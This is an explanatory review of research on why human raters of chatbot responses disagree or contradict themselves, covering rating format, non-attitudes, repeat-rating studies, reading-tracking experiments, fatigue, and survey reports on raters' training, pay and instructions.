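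Overall agreement hardly depended on the format. Two students chose the same option in 59% of direct comparisons (weighted kappa 0.40), and preferences inferred from their separate ratings matched 54% of the time (weighted kappa 0.38). This counts against the common belief that comparisons give cleaner data than scores.

The labels changed more. A student's direct choice matched the preference implied by their separate ratings only 60% of the time, although most mismatches involved a tie. The students also disagreed about different items in the two formats. The gap between two students' scores on an item in one format had a correlation of just 0.2 with their gap in the other. The researchers called an item ambiguous if the two students' scores differed by three points or more. The lists of ambiguous items from the two formats overlapped by 0.25 on a scale from 0 (no shared items) to 1 (identical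 lists), compared with roughly 0.11 for two unrelated lists of about the same sizes.

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the individual items. But they didn't have the students repeat the task in the same format, and without that comparison a correlation of 0.2 is hard to interpret. Suppose half the items are clear, with students disagreeing on 10% of them, and half are contested, with students disagreeing on 50%. Suppose they then do exactly the same task again, and whether they disagree on an item the second time depends only on which kind of item it is. The correlation between the two rounds would be

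(variance of the items' disagreement rates) / (total variance) = 0.2² / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.19

This is almost the reported figure, even though the format never changed and the same items were contested both times. With only two raters per item, chance hides much of the difference between clear and contested items. If the students had firm opposing views, they would disagree on the same items again and the correlation would be higher. Raters' views may not be that firm, since *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the same person often scores similar prompts inconsistently. The format probably matters, but this experiment can't separate its effect from ordinary inconsistency.

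The researchers also replaced the students with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They calculated how predictable each response was under each model and treated the more predictable one as the model's choice. Most of the models agreed closely with each other, with weighted kappas above 0.8. The items they disagreed about were almost entirely different from those the students disagreed about (an overlap below 0.07). Changing from students to models therefore altered the pattern of disagreement more than changing the format did. The study didn't test whether a different group of people would have altered it as much.

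### Data, task and rater factors

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on disagreement and sorts the causes into three groups. Data factors come from the material being rated, such as ambiguous language or missing context. Task factors include the instructions, the rating scale and the interface. Rater factors include personal values, group background, and inconsistency or error.

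All three factors could affect the dice question from earlier. The student didn't say whether they wanted the number or the method, which is a data factor. If the guide asks for the more "helpful" response without defining the word, that is a task factor. The rater may not know enough probability to notice the wrong answer, which is a rater factor. These factors also interact. A guide that put correctness first would settle the choice for a rater who can spot the error, but wouldn't help one who can't.

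How much a rater's background matters depends on the task. Xu and Jurgens cite studies in which political and racial attitudes predicted what people called toxic, but report that demographics don't consistently explain differences on less social tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar. If so, background might explain disagreements about refusals better than disagreements about how long an answer about a necklace should be, but none of these studies tested that.

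They also separate systematic variation, which a model can learn to predict, from random variation, which it can't. Systematic variation can come from carelessness as well as opinion. If a rater always picks the longer response to save time, a reward model could learn that habit just as it learns a real preference for detail.

Fatigue is difficult to place in this scheme. Xu and Jurgens discuss it with satisficing under task factors, because working conditions bring it on, but later list it with confusion as a rater factor. Both descriptions are reasonable, since a long queue is part of the task and the tiredness is the rater's. Xu and Jurgens acknowledge that observed disagreement may mix differences in perspective with confusion and fatigue. They propose designing rating tasks to bring out meaningful disagreement, instead of trying to interpret whatever disagreement a dataset contains.

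### Raters who would accept either answer

Two people can choose different responses without objecting to each other's choices. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that choosing a single winner hides this. For example, one person may say Malaysia became independent in 1957, when Malaya left British rule, and another may say 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Each might accept the other's date, but if a developer makes them pick one, the data will show a disagreement.

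The researchers gave Malaysian participants three responses to each prompt and let them mark any number as acceptable, with a short reason for each decision. The prompts came from local online debates about subjects such as religion, language and work. The final data covered 20 participants and 107 prompts, with three participants judging the responses to each prompt. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three participants. Individual participants accepted more than one response 70% of the time.

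The 79% sounds like strong evidence of shared approval, but it follows almost automatically from how often people said yes. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 64.9%. If they had ticked boxes at random at that rate, the chance of a response winning at least two of three votes would be

3(0.649)²(0.351) + (0.649)³ = 0.717

and the chance of at least two of the three responses doing so would be

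3(0.717)²(0.283) + (0.717)³ = 0.805

Random ticking would therefore give about 80%, slightly more than the researchers found. The participants probably weren't ticking at random, since they had to justify each decision, and some of the reasons the researchers quote are thoughtful. One participant accepted an answer about speaking Malay at a private company because it explained the tension between national identity and workplace habits. But we can't tell from the overall figure whether participants approved several answers after careful thought or just had low standards.

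Chua and colleagues tested whether people who accepted more responses also accepted less popular ones, which would suggest indiscriminate approval. They found no such relationship (r = −0.09), though with 20 participants they could only have detected a fairly strong one. They also didn't ask anyone to choose a single winner from the same responses, so the study shows that people often accept several answers, but not how many forced-choice disagreements would disappear if raters could accept both.

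In MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the effect may be modest. Raters who find two responses about equally good can call a tie or report a slight preference, and Zhang and colleagues excluded pairs on which no rater expressed more than a slight preference. But a strong preference for one response doesn't mean that the other is unacceptable. A rater may significantly prefer the short necklace answer and still think the long one would serve the user well. A rater may also mark both answers acceptable without having any real opinion about either, which survey researchers call a non-attitude.

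## Whether the same rater gives the same answer twice

A developer can look for non-attitudes by asking raters to judge the same pair again later. A rater who firmly prefers the short necklace answer should choose it both times, while one who picked it at random will choose it again about half the time.

Giving raters the same items twice can show whether 70% agreement between raters comes from carelessness or from differences in taste, which adding more raters can't. Suppose each rater guesses on a new random 37% of the items each time. Their second answers would match their first only as often as another careless rater's would, which is 70% of the time. Raters who read everything and have firm but different tastes would repeat all their choices.

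According to *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020), asking a rater the same question twice is the standard way to measure their consistency, but it takes time and money, and raters may become careless or lower their standards as the extra work tires them. If the repeat comes too soon, a rater may also remember the first answer and give it again.

### People who answer without an opinion

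The idea of a non-attitude comes from political surveys. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) studied Americans who had answered the same policy questions three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin.

Some of them might have changed their minds. But if opinions drift gradually, answers four years apart should match less well than answers two years apart, and Converse found that people's first answers predicted their third as well as their second answers did. He proposed that some people had fixed opinions on a question and everyone else answered at random. If s is the share with fixed opinions, then

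P(same side twice) = s + ½(1 − s)

Setting this to 13/20 gives s = 0.30, so out of 100 people, 30 have an opinion and 70 guess. Half of the guessers, 35 people, give the same answer twice by chance, so more than half of the 65 people who look consistent have no opinion. Even after a third interview, 17 or 18 guessers would still look consistent, along with the 30 people who have an opinion.

The model fitted almost perfectly for a question about whether government or private business should run things like housing and electric power. It fitted the other questions less well, and Converse suspected that a small number of people had truly changed their minds on those. To check the objection that the questions were badly written, he picked out people who had raised an issue themselves elsewhere in the interview. Their answers on that issue were much more stable, almost as stable as party loyalties,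 so the wording worked for people who cared about the subject. Converse introduced the name "non-attitudes" in a 1970 essay, according to the biographical article *Philip Converse*.

A rater has an easier job than these voters because both responses are on the screen, and the rater can notice that one is too long without already having an opinion about the topic.

### Preferences formed while answering

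Some answers depend on how the researcher asks the question, in ways that are far from random. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews experiments in which people seemed to form a preference only when asked for one. One experiment took place on the floor of a Las Vegas casino and used two bets:

- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5

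Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and gamblers chose them about equally often. But when the researchers asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put a higher price on the second, including 87% of those who had just chosen the first. The usual explanation is that people setting a price start from the prize of 79 chips and don't lower it enough to allow for the poor odds, while people choosing between bets pay more attention to the odds.

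Economists tried to eliminate these reversals with larger stakes and careful instructions, but the reversals persisted. Two later studies did eliminate them, using markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

A gambler might make the same choice and name the same prices every time, so repeating each question would not reveal this problem. The researcher has to change the wording or the format. Constructed preferences may be one reason the students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment often made direct choices that didn't match their own separate ratings.

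### Repeating a comparison after three days

Few researchers have asked raters to repeat a choice between chatbot responses. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use remembered information about a user, 10 participants judged 75 comparisons again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. They repeated their choice in 17 of the 29 comparisons (58.6%) where they had first called it only "slightly better", and in 34 of the other 46 (74%). The researchers then tested models only on the "much better" labels.

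The 68% is close to what the careless raters in the earlier example would achieve, and no higher than the agreement usually found between different people. But a careful rater with a weak preference can produce similar results. Someone who leans toward A, and would choose it on 75% of occasions, gives the same answer twice with probability

0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625

This rater's labels are still useful, because over many repeats they show which response the rater tends to prefer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels don't record a real preference, but accept that training on a weak preference like this can be reasonable.

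The scale also had an "about the same" option, and a rater who switched to it the second time counted as not repeating the choice. Random answers would therefore match less than half the time. With only 75 comparisons, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 77%, and that range could be wider because the comparisons came from just ten people.

Answers were much more stable in a different task. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then showed them some of the pairs again after a long delay, in reverse order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original. Random ratings spread evenly over the scale would be that close 52% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation unless there were very few repeats. Yet the raters didn't agree much with each other (Krippendorff's alpha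 was 0.373 for overall similarity). Raters can therefore disagree with each other while each stays consistent, at least when they are judging similarity rather than quality.

### Accidental repeats in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeats in two existing datasets. The first was PRISM, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). Its 1,500 raters, from 75 countries, talked to 21 language models and rated the replies with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The system recorded a score from 1 to 100, which the raters didn't see. The second was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They saw no chatbot responses, so their scores aren't preference labels.

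To find similar prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model that turns each text into a list of numbers, and measured how closely the lists matched. Identical texts have a similarity of 1. They then compared the scores the same person gave within each pair, and called them inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity required | 0.9 | 0.7 |
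| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (20%) | 240 of 673 (36%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56% | 37% |
| Average difference in score | 23.7 | 16.3 |

In PRISM, the typical rater appears inconsistent on 56% of pairs, even though only 20% of all pairs are inconsistent. This could happen if a few very consistent raters supplied most of the pairs, but the average difference of 23.7 points makes that unlikely. If 80% of pairs differ by less than 15 points, the other 20% would have to differ by about 59 points or more on average to produce that figure.

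A robustness check in the paper's appendix suggests another explanation for the 56% and the 23.7. It uses the same similarity threshold but has 43,933 PRISM pairs, of which 55% are inconsistent. Both figures probably come from this much larger set.

Most pairs in the larger set are probably different replies to the same prompt, because PRISM shows up to four models' replies to each opening message. A rater who gives a good reply 80 and a poor one 40 is doing what the researchers asked. The smaller set has the same problem, since 135 of its 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies. So neither 56% nor 20% measures how often raters contradict themselves.

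### The 44 identical replies

Ghafouri and colleagues then kept only the inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, reply and model were all the same. They sorted the remaining 44 cases by whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content.

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
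| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

The researchers think the role-model reply could seem balanced one day and evasive another. They attribute the 47 for the repeated question to a rater who hadn't read the reply.

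These percentages describe only the inconsistent cases. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many identical replies received similar scores, so the percentages don't measure how often raters scored identical replies inconsistently. They also acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are.

The categories also depend heavily on the researchers' judgment. They classed all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 cases about opinions, values or creative tasks. This pattern, which they take as support for their scheme, follows largely from their rule that a case is a non-attitude if they can't imagine a preference about it. Only four of the 44 cases concerned ethical or political content, so the sample offers little evidence for the paper's broader claim that people often lack stable preferences about values.

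Some of the 44 may be identical replies rated on the same screen rather than one reply rated at different times. After the opening message, PRISM showed two replies from the same model at each turn, and short replies can be identical. One reply, scored 100 and 50, answers a user thanking the model for its advice. The user's message looks like it came from the middle of a conversation, so the rater may have seen both copies of the reply together. The greeting with three scores can't have come from a single screen, because the opening replies came from different models and later turns had only two replies.

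Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50, which is odd for a slider that doesn't show a number. If the slider started in the middle, some of those scores may come from raters who never moved it. An unmoved slider would reflect disengagement or a fault in the interface, and the rater might still have had a clear opinion about the reply.

### Similar prompts in PluriHarms

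The 673 PluriHarms comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in three of the pairs, both prompts made the same request in different words. In the other four, they thought one prompt was more harmful, for example because it asked for a more graphic description of animal abuse.

But the count of 240 inconsistencies includes every gap of 15 points or more, even when the rater gave the higher score to the prompt that the researchers considered worse. The appendix figures imply that this happened in about 106 of the 240 cases.

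The three equivalent pairs are a better test. The same rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 comparisons (16.7%). The most extreme case involved two requests for help with dangerously increasing a nuclear reactor's power. One mentioned overriding boron controls and "ignoring alarms", and the other adjusting boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater scored the first 100 and the second 0.

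Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a constructed preference that depends on surface wording. However, the two prompts averaged 80 and 65 across all raters, so many people may have seen a difference between them. Someone who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor could mistake the second request for a question about efficiency. That rater would be confused, and explaining the prompt might fix the score.

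The amount of disagreement also depended on where the prompts fell on the scale. Scores near zero leave less room for a large gap. Two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives both averaged 6, and only 5% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Two questions about reverse-engineering software averaged 48 and 49, and 22% of raters scored them that far apart.

### Does removing inconsistent raters change the labels?

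Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent raters changes the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. For this they used a measure that doesn't involve repeated or reworded items. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as child harm and privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = (variance of a rater's scores within a theme) / (average variance of equally large random sets of that rater's scores)

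A ratio well below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. The half of raters with the lower ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

The researchers then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters and calling a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The reported 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, 28 of 150, so the filter they describe changes about 11% of labels. Drawing from a random half would probably change some labels too, but they don't report how many.

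Raters who score everything near 100 can't vary much, which might make harsh raters look consistent. The formula partly corrects for this, because random sets of such a rater's scores would also have a low variance. But it doesn't correct for a rater who reaches the top of the scale on only some themes. In an invented example, two people score five prompts about child safety, ordered from mild to severe, and give the same scores to five prompts on other subjects:

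| | Child-safety prompts | Other prompts | Average score | Inconsistency on child safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 90, 95, 100, 100, 100 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 63.5 | 0.01 |
| Rater 2 | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 45.0 | 1.24 |

Neither rater has contradicted themselves. Rater 2 distinguishes mild prompts from severe ones, but the formula counts this as inconsistency. Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts for PluriHarms that range from benign to clearly harmful, so some of the −0.65 correlation could come from raters like these two. A developer who filtered by this ratio would remove Rater 2. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

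### Inattention and repeated mistakes

Much of this inconsistency could be inattention. A tired rater could score the same greeting 10 and then 100, and so could a rater with no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistency persists among raters who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear items, and that it varies with wording and content. Its persistence among those raters would be good evidence, but they publish no separate results for them, and passing a check doesn't show that someone read every later item. The variation with wording and content is weaker evidence, because people may pay less attention to a greeting than to a political question.

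Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers who want to test raters directly make 5–8% of each person's work repeats, place at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collect 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. With 20 repeats of a two-way choice, someone who always guesses would match 15 or more of their earlier answers only about 2% of the time. The test is much less precise for ordinary raters. A rater who repeats 75% of their choices in the long run could easily score anywhere from 55% to 95% on 20 items.

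Repeats can also miss a rater who makes the same mistake every time. In the dice question, a rater who thinks "helpful" means "teaches well" will choose the clear method with the wrong answer however often the pair comes up. Changing the order of the responses or the wording of the question catches some habits but not others:

| What the rater does | Same pair again | Order reversed | Question reworded |
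|---|---|---|---|
| Has a firm preference | Same choice | Same choice | Same choice |
| Guesses | Same about half the time | Same about half the time | Same about half the time |
| Always picks the first response | Same choice | Opposite choice | Same choice |
| Misunderstands "helpful" | Same choice | Same choice | May change |
| Always picks the longer response | Same choice | Same choice | Same choice |

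A rater who always picks the longer response without reading either one looks the same as a rater with a firm preference. To catch misunderstandings of the criterion, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about what they think it means, or checking whether different groups of raters treat the same items differently. An interview may miss the rater who chooses by length, because that person could know what "helpful" means.

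## What raters read before they choose

Repeating questions doesn't catch a rater who picks the longer response without reading it, but recording what raters look at could. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded this for 1,000 pairs of responses from the "helpful" part of Anthropic's 2022 dialogues and named the resulting dataset PreferRead.

### Tracking reading with a mouse

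In PreferRead, raters see a prompt and two responses with all the text blurred. They move the mouse over the words to make them readable, and the software records where the mouse is and for how long. Unlike laboratory eye tracking, this method works on people's own computers.

The researchers recruited 300 native English speakers through Prolific and paid each $3 to complete a short tutorial and judge ten pairs. Three people judged each pair. The researchers left out the longest tenth of the items, and the remaining prompts averaged 84 words and the responses about 136.

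They calculated several measures from the recordings, including:

- **Reading time:** the time a rater spent on the two responses, divided by the number of words in them.
- **Word coverage:** the share of words on which the mouse rested for at least 160 milliseconds. A shorter visit probably means the mouse was only passing over.
- **Path length:** the number of moves between the prompt and the two responses. A visit to any of the three counts only if it lasts at least one second.

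Suppose a rater reads the question about necklaces, half of the 356-word response and all of the 53-word one, then goes back to the long response and chooses it. The path length is 3. If they spent 90 seconds on the responses and the mouse rested on 200 of the 409 words, the reading time is 220 milliseconds per word and the coverage is 49%.

Even careful readers won't reach 100% coverage, because they barely pause on words like "a" and "the". The researchers also discarded visits to a word that lasted more than four seconds, because the rater had probably been distracted. But this would also discard a visit in which the rater rests the mouse on "51%" while working out the dice problem.

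### What raters re-read and skipped

Raters re-read something in 54% of trials, where a trial is one rater judging one pair of responses. They re-read the response they chose in 38.4% of trials, the prompt in 26.1% and the rejected response in 25.4%. Among raters who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as a final check. Raters returned to the prompt about as often as to the rejected response, although de Langis and colleagues describe returning to the prompt as rare in their abstract.

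The average path length of 2.47 is hard to reconcile with these rates. Reading all three parts once takes two moves, and each part a rater re-reads adds at least one more. The rates therefore imply an average of at least 2.9, unless raters often spent less than a second on one of the parts.

Raters often stopped reading a response before the end. They skipped few words at the start and more as the response went on, especially in the one they rejected. On average they skipped about 22 words of the rejected response and 16 of the chosen one. A rater who stopped early in response B to the dice question would not see its wrong answer.

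Stopping early can be sensible if a response has already gone badly wrong. De Langis and colleagues suspect that raters often recognise the worse response partway through and stop reading it. But some raters may have rejected a response because they stopped before reading the good part at the end.

### Reading without the blur

The blurred display may change how people read. Raters can't easily glance ahead to a conclusion, and rereading takes more effort than moving their eyes. In a pilot survey of 68 people, 20 mentioned the mouse tracking. Seven disliked it because it slowed them down, while some of the eight who liked it felt it helped them focus. If it does help, ordinary raters may skim more than the PreferRead raters did.

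Eye tracking avoids this problem because the text stays visible. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams and mouse movements to follow 59 crowdworkers as they asked chatbots about topics of their choice. The workers made 695 comparisons between two responses shown side by side. They generally paid most attention to the early part of each response. They focused on the opening words of the right-hand response but slightly further down the left-hand one, so the layout may affect what people read. Some barely read the responses, even though the researchers had removed 24 workers after checking how much they viewed and how well they summarised the conversations.

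The crowdworkers tended to spend more time on the response they preferred and to read further into it. Models that used only the text predicted their choices correctly about 55% of the time, and one that used mouse and gaze data reached 64%. The 64% is probably too high, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful measurements using all the comparisons, including those they later tested on. Without this selection, accuracy was 61%. Reading behaviour therefore seems to contain some, but not much, information about the choice.

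Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used a more precise laboratory eye tracker in *OASST-ETC Dataset*. The 24 participants read and rated two responses one after the other, then chose between them. Their eyes skipped about half the words, although the responses averaged only 58 words.

Participants spent slightly longer per word on rejected responses, by about 0.2 standard deviations. "Rejected" here refers to the labels in the original dataset, not to the participants' own choices, so the apparent conflict with the webcam study may not be real. The preferred responses were also longer. If people skip more of a long response, their average time per word could fall even if they like it just as much.

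### Reading and agreement

The three raters on each PreferRead pair didn't agree much (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25). De Langis and colleagues compared the reading of raters who made the same choice with that of raters who disagreed. They report averages and test statistics but no standardised effect sizes, so the last column of the table gives estimates based on the test statistics. These assume three comparisons between two raters for each item, or about 3,000 in total.

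| Measure | Raters who agreed | Raters who disagreed | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | 2.42 | 2.56 | 0.12 |
| Reading time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms | 0.10 |
| Word coverage | 58% | 57% | 0.02 |
| Overlap in the words two raters focused on | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

These are small gaps. The difference in reading time is about six seconds over two responses of average length.

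Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed, while going back and forth between the two responses was more common among those who disagreed. Under the same assumption, agreement is about 6 percentage points higher when raters re-read and about 7 points lower when they go back and forth. Even these estimates may be less certain than the tests suggest, because the same raters appear in many of the comparisons.

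The results for re-reading and path length seem to conflict, since going back to a section always makes the path longer. One possible explanation is that raters who agree go back once to confirm their choice, while those who disagree go back several times because they can't decide.

These are only correlations, so telling all raters to re-read might not improve the labels. A pair with an obvious winner could lead raters both to take one last look at it and to agree. De Langis and colleagues note that skimming doesn't necessarily harm quality, because word coverage was almost the same in both groups. But they measured agreement, not accuracy, and raters who all skim can still agree.

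### Why a long reading time is ambiguous

A rater who spends three minutes on the dice question might be carefully working out the answer themselves, or might be confused about why the method subtracts from one. They might also understand both responses but find it hard to choose between a correct number and a good explanation. Or they might read slowly or have stopped to answer the phone.

A short reading time is also ambiguous. De Langis and colleagues suggest flagging unusually fast reading as potentially low quality, but a rater who knows probability well could spot an error in a probability answer in seconds.

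Some researchers hope to use time to measure how close a choice is. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a drift-diffusion model, in which a rater's leaning starts at zero and wanders at random while drifting toward the response they value more:

S(t) = (r_A − r_B)t + B(t)

Here r_A and r_B are the values the rater gives the two responses, and B(t) is the random wandering. The rater chooses A when S reaches ½ and B when it reaches −½. The chance of choosing A is then the same as in the Bradley-Terry formula. If d is the gap between the values, the average decision time is

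tanh(d/2) / (2d)

which approaches ¼ as the gap shrinks to zero. The units of time are arbitrary, so the table compares each gap with an even choice.

| Gap in value | Chance of choosing the better response | Decision time compared with an even choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 95% |
| 2.2 | 90% | 73% |
| 4 | 98% | 48% |

In theory, a choice that splits 69 to 31 takes only 5% less time than an even one. The formula leaves out reading time, which could easily hide a difference that small.

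Real data so far give little support for using time this way. *ResponseRank* reports that in MultiPref, a rater's time on a pair had a correlation of 0.47 with the length of the text but only −0.05 with agreement on the pair, or −0.08 when comparing times from the same rater. In the same paper, reward models trained to treat faster choices as stronger preferences scored 47.2% on the RewardBench 2 test, compared with 47.7% for models trained with randomly assigned strengths and 52.6% for models trained the ordinary way.

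The recorded time in MultiPref included extra questions and written justifications, so it was a poor measure of how long the choice took. A simpler task might give better results. *ResponseRank* also raises the possibility that some consistently fast raters give low-quality labels, in which case the method would treat their careless choices as strong preferences.

A developer could separate some of these explanations by comparing times across raters and pairs. Most raters should slow down on a close or difficult pair, and a careful or slow reader should take longer on most pairs. If one rater is unusually slow on a few pairs about probability, confusion is more likely, though they may just be checking the calculations.

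### Fatigue over a session

None of these preference studies reports whether labels got worse as raters worked. PreferRead showed each person's ten pairs in random order, so comparing early pairs with late ones would be a fair test. Any decline might be small, however, because ten pairs take only about 20 minutes at the reading speeds above.

The available evidence on fatigue comes from other labelling tasks. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) reports that people labelling conversations began showing signs of fatigue after an hour. That suggests a reasonable time for a break, but tired people don't necessarily give worse labels. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) assumes that fatigue lowers simulated annotators' performance by 2% or 4%, so it can't show how much fatigue affects real people.

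The clearest decline comes from a much longer project, which took more than two months. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

The students also began to give the same label to more tweets in a row, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as a sign that they were working on autopilot. The average run of identical labels rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. But shuffling the labels in the final dataset would produce an average run of about 1.6. The later runs are only a little longer, and a batch with fewer positive tweets could produce them even if the students were labeling carefully.

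Speed didn't explain the decline in agreement, because labeling sped up most early on, while agreement was still high. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. Practice could explain the early speed-up. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) also describes annotators getting faster at the start of a session, and it leaves out later tweets partly to avoid the possible effects of fatigue.

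Scheduling is another possible cause. Later batches overlapped with tests and coursework deadlines, and the students increasingly labelled the same tweet on different days. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for those labelled more than a day apart. The first group contained 901 tweets, so the students must often have been working through the tweets at nearly the same time. The researchers say that the students worked independently and couldn't see each other's labels. But if the students sometimes sat together and discussed the tweets, those conversations would partly explain the high agreement early on.

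## What raters report about instructions, deadlines and pay

Raters have described their work in a union survey, in interviews with journalists and in articles of their own. They usually know whether they were slow because they were confused, tired or on the phone, which a developer can't tell from timing data. They can also explain why somemight rush or cheat, which a developer can't learn from agreement statistics. But none of their accounts comes with the labels they produced, so the effect of their behavior on the data can only be inferred.

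### A survey of 160 data workers

The most detailed figures come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by TechEquity, an advocacy group, and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which organises staff and contractors at Google's parent company. The union announced the results in a press release on September 30 (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). The researchers tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks. Between April and July 2025, 160 US workers answered it, and 15 of them also gave interviews of about an hour.

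The respondents worked for 28 vendors, which supply labour to AI developers. The most common were Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Some respondents evaluated chatbot answers, but others rated search results, wrote content or checked videos for harmful material. The published results don't separate these jobs, so the percentages aren't specific to preference raters. Median pay was $15 an hour, for 29 paid hours a week.

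People with a grievance have more reason to fill in a union survey than people who are content, and the union was campaigning for better pay and job security at GlobalLogic. The last column of the table shows the share of the whole workforce that would have each problem if workers with it had been three times as likely to respond as workers without it. The formula is s / (s + 3(1 − s)), where s is the share in the survey. The factor of three is arbitrary and meant to be harsh.

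| Problem | Share in the survey | Share of the workforce under the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics for staying in good standing are somewhat or very unclear | 86% | 67% |
| At least three hours a week spent waiting for tasks | 66% | 39% |
| No pay for qualification tests | 53% | 27% |
| Tasks without adequate training, several times a week or more | 46% | 22% |
| Training was not effective | 36% | 16% |
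| Suspended at least once | 31% | 13% |

Unclear metrics would still be a problem for most workers, while frequent assignment to unfamiliar tasks would affect fewer than one in four.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity give a much higher figure for unfamiliar tasks, saying that 87% of workers "regularly" get tasks they aren't adequately trained for. They seem to have counted everyone who didn't answer "never", including the 37% of respondents who said it happened only "sometimes", which the survey defined as at least once a month.

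### Unclear standards and thin training

When asked whether their employer clearly stated the metrics for staying in good standing, 50% of respondents called them somewhat unclear, 36% very unclear and 14% completely clear. These answers add up to 100%, so the survey apparently had no "mostly clear" option, and some people who would have chosen it may have chosen "somewhat unclear" instead.

The question was also about how employers judge workers, not how workers should judge responses. A rater may know that the guide prefers the correct dice answer to the well-explained one without knowing how many mistakes lead to a suspension. That uncertainty may be stressful, but it matters less for labels than confusion about how to judge responses.

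Several interviewees described confusion about the work itself. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had almost no training but was expected to reach 97% accuracy, using documents that didn't cover the range of AI responses that came up each day. A Telus worker said his training covered only routine tasks, but the company also gave him complicated ones. A fact-checker in Florida said the instructions changed three or four times in quick succession, and the Project Lily reviewer also complained that the guidelines kept changing. The fact-checker guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of bad or unusable work, but didn't explain where the number came from.

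Workers also find it hard to learn from their mistakes. One who had used several platforms said vendors often reject work without giving a reason. A former worker on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelancers, said managers treated subjective projects as objective. This worker, an expert in business, said a reviewer without that expertise had marked down one of their responses. The worker also said managers often avoided handling appeals properly and told workers to raise their average by doing more good tasks. A rater in this position has a reason to guess what the reviewer will accept instead of recording their own judgment.

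Google has also changed what raters should do when they don't understand a subject. AWU-CWA and TechEquity say that Google used to encourage raters to pass specialised answers to someone with more expertise. In late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Under the newer policy, a rater who knew no probability might rate the dice answers on clarity alone, which would favour the incorrect answer.

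Google said in a statement published by Android Authority that raters also give feedback on style and format. Raters can judge those without knowing the subject. Google also said that ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. If so, bad ratings would matter less for training than for evaluation, where they could still mislead Google about which version of a system is better.

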